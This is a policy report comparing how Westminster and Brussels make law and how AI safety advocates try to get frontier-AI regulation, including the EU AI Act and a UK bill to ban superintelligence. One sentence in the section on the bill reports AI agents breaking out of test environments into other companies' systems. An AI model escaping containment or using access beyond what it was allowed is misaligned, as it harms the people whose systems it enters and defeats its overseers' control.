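# AI safety advocacy in Westminster and Brussels: how the institutions shape strategy

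## How Westminster and Brussels make law, and who decides

AI safety advocates try to persuade governments to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. They focus mainly on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a few mostly American companies build. Some advocates want those companies to test their models before release and report accidents. Others want a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most domains. Bills and campaigns define superintelligence differently, which matters when legislators try to write it into law. Both camps want binding rules with penalties, whereas companies have mostly offered voluntary promises.

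In Europe, such rules can come from the UK Parliament, at Westminster in London, which makes law for the United Kingdom, or from the institutions of the European Union, most of them in Brussels, which make law for 27 countries. In both systems, somebody proposes a text, two chambers amend it, and officials fill in the details afterwards. But ministers dominate nearly every stage at Westminster, while no single group has that much control in Brussels.

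### A government bill at Westminster

Voters elect the 650 members of the House of Commons (MPs). Members of the House of Lords (peers) are unelected, and most hold their seats for life. The prime minister and most other ministers are MPs, and their party normally has more MPs than all other parties combined. An MP or peer who is neither a minister nor an opposition spokesperson is a backbencher.

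Ministers choose which bills to bring forward in each session of Parliament, which lasts about a year but can run much longer. The monarch reads out their plans in the King's Speech, which opens the session. Each bill in the programme gets a team of officials in the relevant department. The team works on a draft with departmental lawyers and the government's specialist drafters, the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel, according to the University of Bath's guide to parliamentary bills. A Cabinet committee must approve the draft before a minister can introduce it. Ministers and officials have made most of the choices in the text before MPs see it.

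The bill then goes through five stages in each House, which the Institute for Government's *The legislative process in parliament* sets out in order:

- First reading is a formality. A clerk reads the title and Parliament publishes the text.
- At second reading MPs debate the principle of the bill and vote on it as a whole. They cannot yet change the wording. Straight afterwards the Commons votes on a programme motion, which fixes the timetable for everything that remains.
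- In committee a small group of MPs, in proportion to party strength, goes through the bill clause by clause. It can also take evidence from outsiders.
- At report stage any MP can propose amendments, and the Speaker, who chairs the Commons, picks the ones that the House will debate.
- Third reading is a last debate of up to an hour, and a last vote.

A bill can start in either House. When the second House amends it, the bill goes back to the first, and the two exchange versions until they agree or the bill falls. Parliamentarians call this ping-pong. Once both Houses agree, the monarch gives Royal Assent, and the bill becomes an Act.

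Many Acts leave the detail to secondary legislation, which is rules that ministers make later under powers in the Act. Parliament can normally accept or reject these rules but not amend them. An advocate who wins a broad power in an Act may therefore have won very little until a minister uses it.

Backbenchers can also introduce bills, known as private member's bills, but these get little parliamentary time unless the government helps. One of them, introduced by the Labour MP Alex Sobel in 2026, would prohibit superintelligence. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq that September, it was unlikely to progress much further without government backing.

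### Why ministers usually win

Ministers control most of the debating time in the Commons. UK Parliament's *Arrangement of public business*, a standing order of the Commons, gives government business precedence at every sitting, with listed exceptions such as 20 days a session for the opposition parties. Supporters of a proposal that ministers dislike can struggle to get an hour of debate. Ministers can also use a programme motion to set in advance when debate on their own bills will end.

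Parties also use whips to discipline their members. A whip is a party's instruction to its MPs or peers on how to vote, and also the officer who enforces it. The strictest instruction is the three-line whip, named after the number of times the party underlines the vote. MPs who defy it can lose their chance of promotion, or "lose the whip", which means that the party expels them from its group in Parliament. Labour suspended seven of its MPs in this way in July 2024 after they voted against the government over the two-child limit on benefits. The Institute for Government's *Whips* explains that whips also carry backbenchers' complaints to the leadership, and that the chief whip advises the Cabinet on how likely a bill is to pass. Unhappy backbenchers can therefore influence a minister before any vote.

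Ministers and the parliamentary private secretaries who assist them must resign before they can vote against the government. The Institute for Government's *Payroll vote* counted 156 of them in the Commons in July 2026 (95 ministers and 61 private secretaries), up from 101 in 1960. MPs in other posts are also expected to be loyal, though less strictly. Three Labour MPs lost their unpaid roles as trade envoys after they opposed the government on a welfare bill.

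According to the Institute for Government's *How big is the Labour government's majority?*, Labour had 403 voting MPs as of 24 August 2026 and everyone else had 236, a working majority of 167. These figures exclude the Speaker and deputies, who do not vote, and the seven Sinn Féin MPs, who do not take their seats. If every other MP voted against the government, 84 Labour MPs would have to join them to defeat it. The Institute gives the number as 83, but on its own figures that would leave the government ahead by 320 votes to 319. Because 156 Labour MPs cannot rebel without resigning, the 84 would have to come from the remaining backbenchers, and would be just over a third of that group of about 247.

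The Commons seldom rejects a government bill. It last did so at second reading in 1986 and at third reading in 1977. Ministers also propose almost all the amendments that succeed in committee. When they like a backbencher's idea, they normally table their own version at report stage as a government amendment, which normally passes. So the usual way for an outsider's wording to get into a UK Act is for a minister to adopt it.

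Even a government with a big majority can be forced to change a bill by its own MPs. In the summer of 2025 more than 100 Labour MPs threatened to vote down a bill on disability benefits, and ministers dropped the central part of it to get the rest through. But constituents would have felt those cuts within months, and there has been no comparable revolt over AI.

### What the House of Lords can do

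No party has a majority in the Lords. UK Parliament's *Lords membership* listed 246 Conservatives, 216 Labour peers and 74 Liberal Democrats in June 2026, along with 156 crossbenchers, who belong to no party. Labour, the governing party, held a little over a quarter of the seats. To win a contested vote, ministers need support from other parties or the crossbenchers, or low turnout among their opponents.

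The Lords also has looser rules. No programme motion limits debate, and nobody selects amendments, so peers can debate every one. Whips are less strict too. The Lords is therefore the chamber where a minister will have to answer an advocate's detailed point, such as one about the definition of a frontier model, at length.

Peers usually cannot stop a government that is determined to pass a bill. If they reject a bill that began in the Commons, the Parliament Act 1911 allows MPs to pass an identical one in the next session and send it for Royal Assent without the Lords' agreement. The Lords has even less power over bills purely about tax and public spending. Under the Salisbury Convention, peers also do not block a bill at second reading if it carries out a governing party's manifesto commitments.

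Delay still gives peers some leverage, because ministers are short of time and do not want to fight for a bill twice. According to Mondaq, AI and copyright dominated the ping-pong over the Data (Use and Access) Bill in 2025, with peers repeatedly sending the bill back to try to make AI companies disclose the works they train on. The Commons won on the main point, but the peers secured a government commitment to publish reports on the subject.

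### An EU law from proposal to detailed rules

Three institutions share lawmaking in Brussels. The European Commission is the EU's executive, with one commissioner from each member state. The European Parliament has 720 elected members (MEPs). The Council of the EU consists of ministers from the 27 national governments. Most EU laws, including the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, go through the ordinary legislative procedure.

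In most fields, only the Commission can propose a law, a power known as the right of initiative. Parliament, the Council or EU citizens, through a petition, can ask for a proposal. The Commission decides whether to make one, but the Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure* notes that it must explain its decision either way. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a regulation, which binds everyone throughout the EU directly, according to the Belgian foreign ministry's guide to EU legislation. A directive, the main alternative, sets a goal and leaves each country to write its own law to reach it.

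Parliament and the Council then work on the proposal in parallel. In Parliament, it goes to the committee responsible for the subject, which appoints an MEP as rapporteur. The rapporteur drafts Parliament's position and leads its negotiators. Each of the other political groups (alliances of national parties with similar politics) appoints a shadow rapporteur, who follows the proposal for that group and negotiates compromises with the rapporteur. The European Parliament's *The Ordinary Legislative Procedure* describes both roles. The AI Act unusually had two lead committees and two rapporteurs, the Italian Social Democrat Brando Benifei and the Romanian Liberal Dragoș Tudorache.

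The committee votes on the draft and can decide to open negotiations based on it. Its decision is announced to the plenary, the full Parliament, where a tenth of MEPs can force a vote. This check is weaker than it may seem. *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025) counts 187 such committee mandates to negotiate between 2019 and 2024, of which opponents challenged 20 in plenary and overturned none. Another 93 mandates came from amendments that the plenary itself adopted.

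In the Council, a working party of national experts examines the text first. Harder questions go up to Coreper, the committee of the member states' ambassadors, and then to ministers. One member state holds the Council presidency for six months at a time, chairing meetings and negotiating on the Council's behalf. On most subjects the Council decides by qualified majority, a vote weighted by population. A group of states large enough to prevent such a majority is called a blocking minority and can hold out for changes. The Council agreed its position on the AI Act in December 2022, and Parliament adopted its own position in June 2023.

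The next stage is the trilogues, closed negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission on the final text. The treaties do not mention them, but they started in the 1990s as an informal convenience and have become the normal way to finish a law. According to Del Monte, there were 973 trilogue meetings in the 2019–24 term, and 118 of 415 laws passed without any. The negotiators work from a document with four columns, one for each institution's position and one for the compromise. They reached a deal on the AI Act in December 2023, after a final session that ran for three days.

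Both institutions still have to approve the deal. MEPs can still amend it, but any amendment would have to go back to the Council, so in practice they vote on the whole package. Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024 and the Council in May. If the two cannot agree, the procedure allows for a second and third reading, with deadlines and a higher voting threshold in Parliament (361 of the 720 MEPs, however many turn up). These provisions are rarely needed, and in the last term every law passed at first reading or early in the second.

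Much of an EU law's content is added after the law is passed, through delegated and implementing acts adopted by the Commission. A delegated act supplements or amends non-essential parts of the law and takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. An implementing act sets uniform conditions for applying the law, and a committee of member states usually checks it first. The AI Act provides for both. For example, the Commission can use a delegated act to change the threshold at which a model counts as especially risky.

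### Why nobody controls the whole path in Brussels

A British prime minister with a majority can decide on a law and get it passed, but no one in Brussels has that power. The Commission decides whether to propose a law but has no vote on it afterwards. The European Parliament explains that it and the Council must approve an identical text. Commissioners may not sit as MEPs, so the executive has no payroll vote of office-holders bound to support it. The largest political group in Parliament, the centre-right European People's Party, has only about a quarter of the seats. The Council brings together governments of the left, right and centre, some of which will lose office during the negotiations.

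The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models, the part of the law that now matters most for frontier AI. The European Parliament and the Council added it after ChatGPT appeared. At Westminster, a change of that size would have needed a minister's support.

Dispersed power in Brussels lets new ideas in, but it also gives opponents more places to remove them. Advocates can persuade Parliament's rapporteur but not the Council, or persuade both and then find the detailed rules weaker than they expected from the law. The Commission can also withdraw a proposal before Parliament and the Council have agreed on it, as it did in 2025 with a planned directive on liability for harm from AI.

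### What each system has on frontier AI in late 2026

The EU regulates AI through a binding law, the AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024. Most of the Act concerns uses of AI. It bans a few, such as social scoring, and regulates others, such as software that screens job applicants. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can perform many different tasks. Their providers must keep technical documentation, give information to the firms that build on the models, have a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data, though open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements.

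The Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable models, which it classes as posing systemic risk. It presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and the Commission can designate others. Providers must assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the models against theft, and test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, oversees compliance. Providers can show that they comply by following the code of practice, which independent experts drafted under the AI Office. The Commission published the code in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

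These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them followed a year later. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate models, order providers to restrict or withdraw them, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act does not limit how capable a model may be.

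The UK has no Act dedicated to AI. In its first King's Speech, in July 2024, Labour raised the prospect of legislation on the developers of the most powerful models. About 20 months later, the sponsor of a private member's bill on AI complained in Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* that neither a bill nor a consultation had followed. A new session opened in May 2026 without an AI bill, and Mondaq does not expect another King's Speech before late 2027.

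Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, warned on 30 November that AI may soon improve itself with little or no human direction (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He has set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs, and wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in November 2027. Asked about a domestic AI bill, he indicated that common international principles should come first, and the government has given no timetable for one (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). Meanwhile, ministers have added a clause on AI incidents to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is still before Parliament.

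Britain does have expertise. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body set up in 2023, tests frontier models and studies their risks. Its American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). But AISI relies on the companies' cooperation. Anthropic chose not to submit one of its 2026 models, Claude Mythos 5.1, for testing before release, and no British law required it to.

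An advocate in Brussels can therefore try to strengthen, defend or enforce an existing law, while an advocate in London is still trying to get a first law passed. Anyone who wants an outright ban on superintelligence has no existing law to build on in either place.

### Advocates and industry in the two capitals

In London, ControlAI campaigns for binding rules on superintelligence and lobbies MPs and peers individually. PauseAI UK, part of an international protest movement, wants to halt development of the most powerful systems. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, advises officials on extreme risks, including AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute researches the effects of AI on society and argues for stronger regulation. In polling it commissioned, 89 per cent of respondents backed an independent regulator.

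In Brussels, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, pressed early for the AI Act to cover general-purpose models. The Future Society, another non-profit, has worked on the rules for those models and on the code of practice. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil-liberties groups, cares more about surveillance than about loss of control over AI, but it often wants the same legal mechanisms.

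The technology industry has its own trade association in London, techUK, but the leading developers hardly need it to get a hearing. In the days before his November statement, Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and London-based Google DeepMind, and planned a call with the head of OpenAI. The large trade associations in Brussels are DigitalEurope and CCIA Europe. The French developer Mistral AI has a further advantage there because its home government votes in the Council.

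Industry often argues in both cities that regulation keeps new models away. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the US, developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU. The gap is modest, and the UK has no AI Act, so such a law cannot account for most of the EU figure.

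| Stage | Who decides | What an outsider can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| UK: legislative programme | Prime minister and Cabinet | A commitment to a bill in the manifesto or King's Speech |
| UK: drafting | Departmental ministers and officials; a Cabinet committee approves | A particular duty or definition in the draft; a public consultation |
| UK: House of Commons | MPs, on the government's timetable and mostly under its whip | A chance to give evidence in committee; an amendment that a minister could adopt |
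| UK: House of Lords | Peers, with no party in the majority | A full debate, a minister's assurance on the record, or a vote that makes the Commons think again |
| UK: ping-pong | Both Houses, though the Commons usually prevails | A concession in return for peers giving way |
| UK: secondary legislation | Ministers; Parliament accepts or rejects | Changes to the draft before ministers lay it before Parliament |
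| EU: proposal | Commission | A new proposal, or a problem's inclusion in one already under way |
| EU: Parliament's position | Rapporteur, shadow rapporteurs and lead committee, then the plenary | Amendments for a rapporteur, shadow or other MEP to table |
| EU: Council's position | National experts, ambassadors and ministers, under the presidency | A national government's support for a change, or its resistance to one |
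| EU: trilogue | Negotiators for Parliament and the Council, with the Commission taking part | Compromise wording, or a refusal to trade a provision away |
| EU: adoption | Parliament's plenary and the Council | A vote for or against the whole deal |
| EU: detailed rules | Commission and AI Office, subject to checks by member states, Parliament or the Council | Changes to draft acts, guidance and the code of practice |

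## Getting a law onto the agenda

A British advocate who wants a law on frontier AI can ask a party to promise one, a backbencher to introduce one, a committee of MPs to recommend one or the public to petition for one. In Brussels, almost every request for a law ends up with the Commission. Campaigners have tried most of these routes since 2020. Their efforts have led to a law in the EU, but in Britain they have led only to a broken promise, a stalled bill and a good deal of attention.

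### Labour's manifesto promise

Labour campaigned in the July 2024 election on a promise of "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and won a large majority. The wording of the promise was about as good as AI safety advocates could have hoped for.

A manifesto promise does help advocates. The Salisbury Convention would protect the resulting bill in the Lords. Civil servants study the manifestos before an election, so officials are already working on the subject when a new minister arrives. Labour MPs can also press for the bill without looking disloyal, because they all stood on the manifesto that promised it. Alex Sobel, for example, quoted the promise to his own government in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, and attributed the delay to "competing priorities".

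The promise began to weaken within a fortnight of the election. In the King's Speech that July, the government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", and none of the roughly 40 bills listed alongside the speech would have regulated AI developers. Computer Weekly reports that there was then talk of a draft bill by the end of 2024, and later of a consultation in late 2025, but neither appeared.

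By then ministers had changed their position. In November 2025, Baroness Lloyd agreed in a written answer that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" but added that Britain already regulates AI through existing rules (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). When peers asked about AI legislation in July 2026, two months after another King's Speech without an AI bill, the minister pointed to the "regulation for growth Bill", which is meant to make regulation better at encouraging growth (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Yet the government had itself indicated that frontier AI needs new primary legislation, according to Computer Weekly.

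Nobody could force ministers to keep the promise. The courts will not enforce it. When the businessman Stuart Wheeler sued the government in 2008 for refusing a referendum he said Labour had promised on the EU's Lisbon Treaty, the High Court held that such promises are a matter for politics. Voters can punish a government only at the next election, when few of them will be thinking about frontier AI. The promise also had no date and specified no duties, so ministers could always claim to be working on it. Andy Burnham then inherited it from another leader.

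MPs get one formal chance to complain about a missing bill, when they debate the King's Speech for several days and can table amendments regretting what it leaves out. In 2017 the Labour MP Stella Creasy used such an amendment to demand free abortions in England for women from Northern Ireland, and ministers gave way before the vote because enough Conservatives were ready to support her. But that government had no majority of its own, while Burnham's has a comfortable one.

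### A private member's bill to ban superintelligence

ControlAI wrote its own bill rather than wait for the government. Sobel introduced it on 8 September 2026 as the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill.

Backbench MPs can introduce a bill in three ways. A ballot each session picks 20 of them, whose bills get priority on the 13 Fridays that the Commons normally reserves for private members' bills. Any MP can also present a bill without making a speech. The Ten Minute Rule, which Sobel used, gives a backbencher ten minutes on a Tuesday or Wednesday to argue for a new law, and one opponent can reply. Peers can introduce bills in the Lords.

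The Ten Minute Rule is attractive because of the audience it offers. UK Parliament (2026) listed Sobel's motion in the main part of the day, after ministerial statements on Israel-Palestine and online safety. He made his case in terms of sovereignty. *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, quotes him warning of a "rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and telling colleagues that Britain had to "take back control", the Brexit campaign's slogan.

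The draft published as ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage UK security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Pinsent Masons quotes almost identical wording from September.

Under this definition, a system's legality depends on whether it could overpower the state, regardless of its intelligence. A system that outperformed every living scientist but could not overcome the police would be legal, while a much narrower system that could disable military networks might not be. Judges would not have to decide what intelligence is, but prosecutors would have a problem because the strongest evidence that a system could overpower the government would come only after it had done so.

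**The offences.** The draft therefore goes after the steps that lead to superintelligence as well, which it calls precursors.

| Offence in ControlAI's draft | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Developing superintelligence or facilitating its development, intentionally or recklessly | Life imprisonment; for a company, £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
| Deploying or operating superintelligence | The same |
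| Automating AI research, so that AI systems choose aims or methods that no person approved in advance | The same |
| Failing to take the precautions that ministers prescribe for training AI | A fine that ministers would set |
| Concealing information or obstructing inspectors | Two years in prison, a fine, or both |

The first offence is broad. Facilitating includes any work designed to make an AI system materially better at hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money or developing dangerous technology on its own. A company that trained a model to break into networks could be guilty even if it planned to sell the model to defenders, because the draft rules out good intentions as a defence. Frontier developers could therefore break this law well before anyone had built a superintelligence. The ban on automated research may be less strict than it looks, because a developer could comply by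 having a person approve each stage, and the draft does not say how carefully that person must check the work.

The bill would apply only to activity in the UK. It could stop Google DeepMind from working on superintelligence in London, but an American company could continue that work in California. To address this, ControlAI proposes requiring the home secretary to seek a worldwide ban, with at least one ministerial meeting in each half of the year. A home secretary who tried and failed to secure a ban would still have obeyed the law.

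The draft also contains errors. The clause that sets the fine for ignoring precautions, for instance, refers to section 13(7), but the offence is in section 13(9). Government drafters would fix these quickly. The draft leaves harder work, such as deciding what precautions a developer must take, for ministers to settle in secondary legislation, so even if Parliament had passed it, much of the ban would still have been unwritten.

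### The letter and the refusal

The government rejected the bill on the day Sobel introduced it. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government was still "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security.

Three days later ControlAI published a letter in which more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. The signatories included the former Labour shadow chancellor John McDonnell, the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith, the former Northern Ireland first minister Arlene Foster, and the former civil service head Robin Butler (Stan, 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*). Fifteen signatories had been ministers. The government repeated that the bill was not the right approach.

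The list is impressive, and its spread of parties made the cause hard to dismiss as fringe, but it was weaker as a threat to the government. Of the people just named, only McDonnell has a vote in the Commons. Defeating the government there would take 84 Labour MPs, more than the letter's signatories from all parties and both Houses combined. By then, at least 125 parliamentarians had backed ControlAI's milder call for binding regulation, so some of those supporters evidently stopped short of a ban.

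Before he introduced the bill, Sobel accepted in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that it might not deliver an international agreement, but argued that it would "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep". By the end of November Burnham was calling for international guardrails on AI, though the bill probably deserves little credit for that. Over the summer, AI agents had broken out of test environments and into other companies' systems, and the AI minister had reported to Parliament on these incidents the day before Sobel spoke (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*).

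The bill may also serve as a model abroad. ControlAI told Pinsent Masons that it was working with legislators in other countries on similar bans. Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar have proposed such a ban in the United States (Mondaq, 2026).

### What happened on 13 November

The Commons had set the bill's second reading for Friday 13 November 2026, but the debate did not take place. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists 22 private members' bills for that day, but not Sobel's, and gives no reason for its absence. A sponsor can move a bill to a later Friday, and loses little by doing so if the bill has no prospect of a debate.

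It would have had no prospect. The Commons takes the bills in order on a Friday, from 9.30am to 2.30pm, and a single debate can fill most of that time. An opponent can keep talking unless the sponsor finds at least 100 MPs to vote to end the debate, on a day when most MPs are in their constituencies. At 2.30pm a clerk reads out the titles of the remaining bills, and a single MP can put off any of them by shouting "Object". In the 2025 Commons proceedings that Westminster Brief reproduces, objections put off one bill after another, including one on safety in multi-storey car parks. A bill with the same title was back on the list for 13 November 2026, in twentieth place. Thirteen of the 22 bills that day belonged to one MP, the Conservative member for Christchurch.

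The Homes and Planning Bill, which would have restricted second homes, stalled even though it was first on the list. Its Liberal Democrat sponsor, Andrew George, said that ministers had blocked it (ABC Money's *Second-home planning bill stalls at second reading* (2026)). If ministers will block a bill on second homes, they would certainly block one that threatens Google DeepMind's staff with life imprisonment.

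A private members' bill's chance of becoming law varies a good deal by type. Between 2010 and 2024, a session typically produced between five and about two dozen private members' Acts from a hundred or more bills. Most of these Acts came from the ballot, though in an ordinary session only a minority of the 20 ballot bills passed. Most bills start under the Ten Minute Rule or when an MP presents them without a speech, but only a handful of these become law. Parallel Parliament tells readers not to expect such a bill to progress unless it is high on the list or nobody objects to it.

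The Ten Minute Rule bills that succeed tend to be modest. The Holocaust (Return of Cultural Objects) (Amendment) Act 2019, which began as one, had the government's support and removed an expiry date from an existing law. Most private members' bills that start in the Lords fail in the Commons. The Conservative peer Chris Holmes got his bill for an AI regulator through the Lords in May 2024, but it fell because of the general election.

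An advocate who wants a law would do better to wait for the private members' bill ballot and approach the MPs who win it. The bill would still need ministers not to oppose it, and they oppose an outright ban.

### A recommendation from MPs

A select committee's call for a bill carries more authority than a single backbencher's. These committees of MPs from several parties examine government policy, and outsiders can send them evidence. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could pause dangerous training, require independent checks of developers' safety claims and block a model's release.

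This law would be more ordinary than Sobel's and closer to what Labour promised. A minister could adopt most of it without defining superintelligence. But ministers only have to reply to the committee, which they are supposed to do within two months, and the next parliamentary session is unlikely to start before late 2027.

### Getting a proposal out of the Commission

In Brussels an outsider cannot find a friendly backbencher to introduce a bill, because MEPs do not share the Commission's right of initiative.

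In Brussels, the closest thing to a manifesto is the political guidelines that a candidate for Commission president presents to the European Parliament before it votes on the appointment. In July 2019 Ursula von der Leyen promised in hers to propose AI legislation within her first 100 days. The Commission published only a white paper, or discussion document, in that time, and took almost 17 months to propose the AI Act. She kept the promise late, but Labour has not kept its own. One likely reason is that proposing laws is the Commission's main job, and it does not have to find debating time for them or win over backbenchers.

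Each autumn the Commission sets out its plans for the following year in a work programme, which lists the new proposals it intends to make and any old ones it intends to withdraw. For an advocate, getting a proposal listed among the new ones matters more than sympathetic speeches.

Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets Parliament ask the Commission to propose a law. A majority of all MEPs must vote for the request, and the Commission has agreed with Parliament to reply within three months. The Council can make a similar request under Article 241.

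The Commission can refuse Parliament's requests for laws, but they sometimes have an effect. In October 2020 Parliament adopted two requests on AI, one for a law on ethics and one for a law on liability, meaning who pays when an AI system causes harm. Each included a complete draft. The first met little resistance because the Commission was already working on what became the AI Act. The second led to a proposal, but Parliament could not stop it from being dropped.

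### The AI Liability Directive

The liability request passed by 626 votes to 25. Axel Voss, the German conservative who wrote it, wanted operators of high-risk AI systems to pay for the harm those systems cause, even when nobody had been careless, and to carry insurance for it.

The Commission responded in September 2022 by proposing the AI Liability Directive. The Commission took up the subject Parliament had chosen but decided the contents itself, and made the rules much milder than Parliament had wanted. Victims would still have had to show that somebody was at fault, but courts could have ordered companies to hand over evidence and, in some cases, presumed that the fault had caused the harm.

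The directive then made little progress while lawmakers worked on the AI Act and a broader update of the rules on defective products. Several governments doubted that it was necessary. Voss became rapporteur and wanted to press on, but an MEP drafting another committee's opinion called the law premature. In February 2025 the Commission listed the directive for withdrawal in its work programme, citing "no foreseeable agreement". Voss protested, but the Commission formally withdrew the text that October.

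Parliament's legal position was weak. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2015 that the Commission may withdraw a proposal at any time before the Council has acted on it, but must explain its decision and may not use withdrawal to veto changes it dislikes. Parliament and the Council could have used that ruling if they had been close to a deal. But neither had adopted a position after more than two years, so it was hard to accuse the Commission of blocking an agreement.

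The episode suggests that an overwhelming vote in Parliament is enough to start a law but does little to protect it afterwards. A proposal is safer the further it has advanced, especially once the Council has adopted a position, because national governments then have a stake in finishing it. Advocates who win a proposal in Brussels should therefore move faster than most do.

The loss was only partial, because the updated product rules passed in 2024 treat software as a product. People can therefore claim compensation for injury or damage that a defective AI system causes. The rules do not cover some other harms, such as discrimination by a recruitment tool.

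### Reviews written into the AI Act

Article 112 of the AI Act gives advocates a way back onto the agenda without having to persuade anyone that the subject deserves attention. It requires the Commission to review the Act on fixed dates:

- Once a year, it must consider whether to change the list of banned practices and the list of high-risk uses, and report its findings to Parliament and the Council.
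- By August 2028, it must evaluate whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources.
- By August 2029, and every four years after that, it must report on the Act as a whole.

The Commission must propose amendments "if necessary", and it decides whether they are. But the annual review of banned practices is the obvious place in EU law to argue for a ban on superintelligence, because the official who receives the argument has a duty to consider whether the bans need changing. Adding a ban would still take an amending law agreed by Parliament and the Council, whereas the Commission can add high-risk uses far more quickly by delegated act.

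Opponents of a law can also use its scheduled reviews. A company that thinks the duties on frontier models are too heavy, for example, can ask for lighter ones.

### Petitions and citizens' initiatives

British citizens and UK residents can sign petitions on Parliament's website. Petitions stay open for six months. The government responds to those that get 10,000 signatures, and MPs consider debating those that get 100,000.

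AI safety petitions on the UK Parliament site have done badly. Woolley's *Seek a global ban on superintelligence*, which asked the government to negotiate one, had 63 signatures in June 2026, about halfway through its six months. Another, calling for AI legislation, had 36. Polls find large majorities in favour of regulating AI, but supporters do not necessarily look for a petition to sign. Successful petitions generally have a newspaper, a celebrity or a big mailing list behind them.

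Collecting ten thousand signatures is also a lot of work for a government reply. An advocate who knows one helpful MP or peer can get a reply with almost no effort by having them ask a written question. Baroness Lloyd's statement on superintelligence in November 2025 answered one such question, tabled exactly two weeks earlier.

A European Citizens' Initiative takes more work. Organisers from at least seven member states must first register it with the Commission. They then have 12 months to collect a million signatures from EU citizens, and must reach a minimum number in at least seven countries. Each country's minimum is its number of MEPs multiplied by 720, so it ranges from 4,320 in Malta to 69,120 in Germany. National authorities check the signatures.

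This requires support from roughly one person in 450, compared with one in 700 for a debate in Britain. The bigger obstacle is having to campaign in several languages at once.

A successful initiative gets a meeting with the Commission, a public hearing in Parliament and a formal reply within six months. The Commission does not have to propose a law, as the Court of Justice confirmed in 2019. Right2Water, the first initiative to pass a million signatures, helped bring about new rules on drinking water, but only in 2020, some seven years after the campaign. End the Cage Age, on farm animals, got almost 1.4 million signatures and a promise of legislation by the end of 2023. The Commission missed that deadline, so its promises, like Labour's, may not be kept.

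The best-known attempt involving AI was Reclaim Your Face, which EDRi and its allies ran in 2021 and 2022 to ban mass surveillance with facial recognition and similar technology. It collected fewer than 100,000 of the million signatures it needed. Even so, the AI Act restricts police use of live facial recognition, because the same organisations were also lobbying MEPs to amend the bill already before them.

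The European Parliament accepts petitions from a single person, so advocates don't need a large following to submit one. Its petitions committee can ask the Commission for an answer and occasionally holds a hearing.

### A law, a debate or a reply

Of these routes, only those that go through a government or the Commission have much chance of producing a law on frontier AI.

| Route | What it takes | What it can realistically deliver |
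|---|---|---|
| UK manifesto promise | A party leadership that agrees, and then wins | A law, if ministers still want one after the election |
| UK ballot bill | An MP with a high place in the ballot | A debate; a law if ministers do not object |
| UK Ten Minute Rule bill | One MP and a slot | A speech, press coverage and a government position |
| UK select committee report | Evidence that persuades a committee | A detailed recommendation and a reply |
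| UK petition | 10,000 or 100,000 signatures | A reply, or probably a debate |
| Commission work programme | A commissioner who wants the law | A proposal, and usually a law some years later |
| Article 225 request | 361 MEPs | A reply; sometimes a proposal, on the Commission's terms |
| European Citizens' Initiative | A million signatures across at least seven countries | A hearing and a reply; occasionally a proposal |
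| AI Act review | Evidence, delivered before the Commission reports | A published assessment; perhaps an amending law |

A debate or a reply can still be useful. Sobel's bill forced the government to state a position on superintelligence within hours. The government also admitted that it was looking at narrower measures, so advocates learned what to ask for next. But they would have to ask the people drafting those measures, most of whom are unelected.

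## Reaching the ministers and officials who draft the law

In both capitals, someone who reaches the drafters of a law early can get a duty or a definition into the text without having to win a vote. The companies the law would bind also know this, and they have had far more meetings with drafters than AI safety advocates have.

### Whom to see in London

Kanishka Narayan, whom Burnham appointed in July 2026, is the minister responsible for frontier AI. He works jointly in the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government, and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. He attends Cabinet but is not a full cabinet minister (Ball, 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*).

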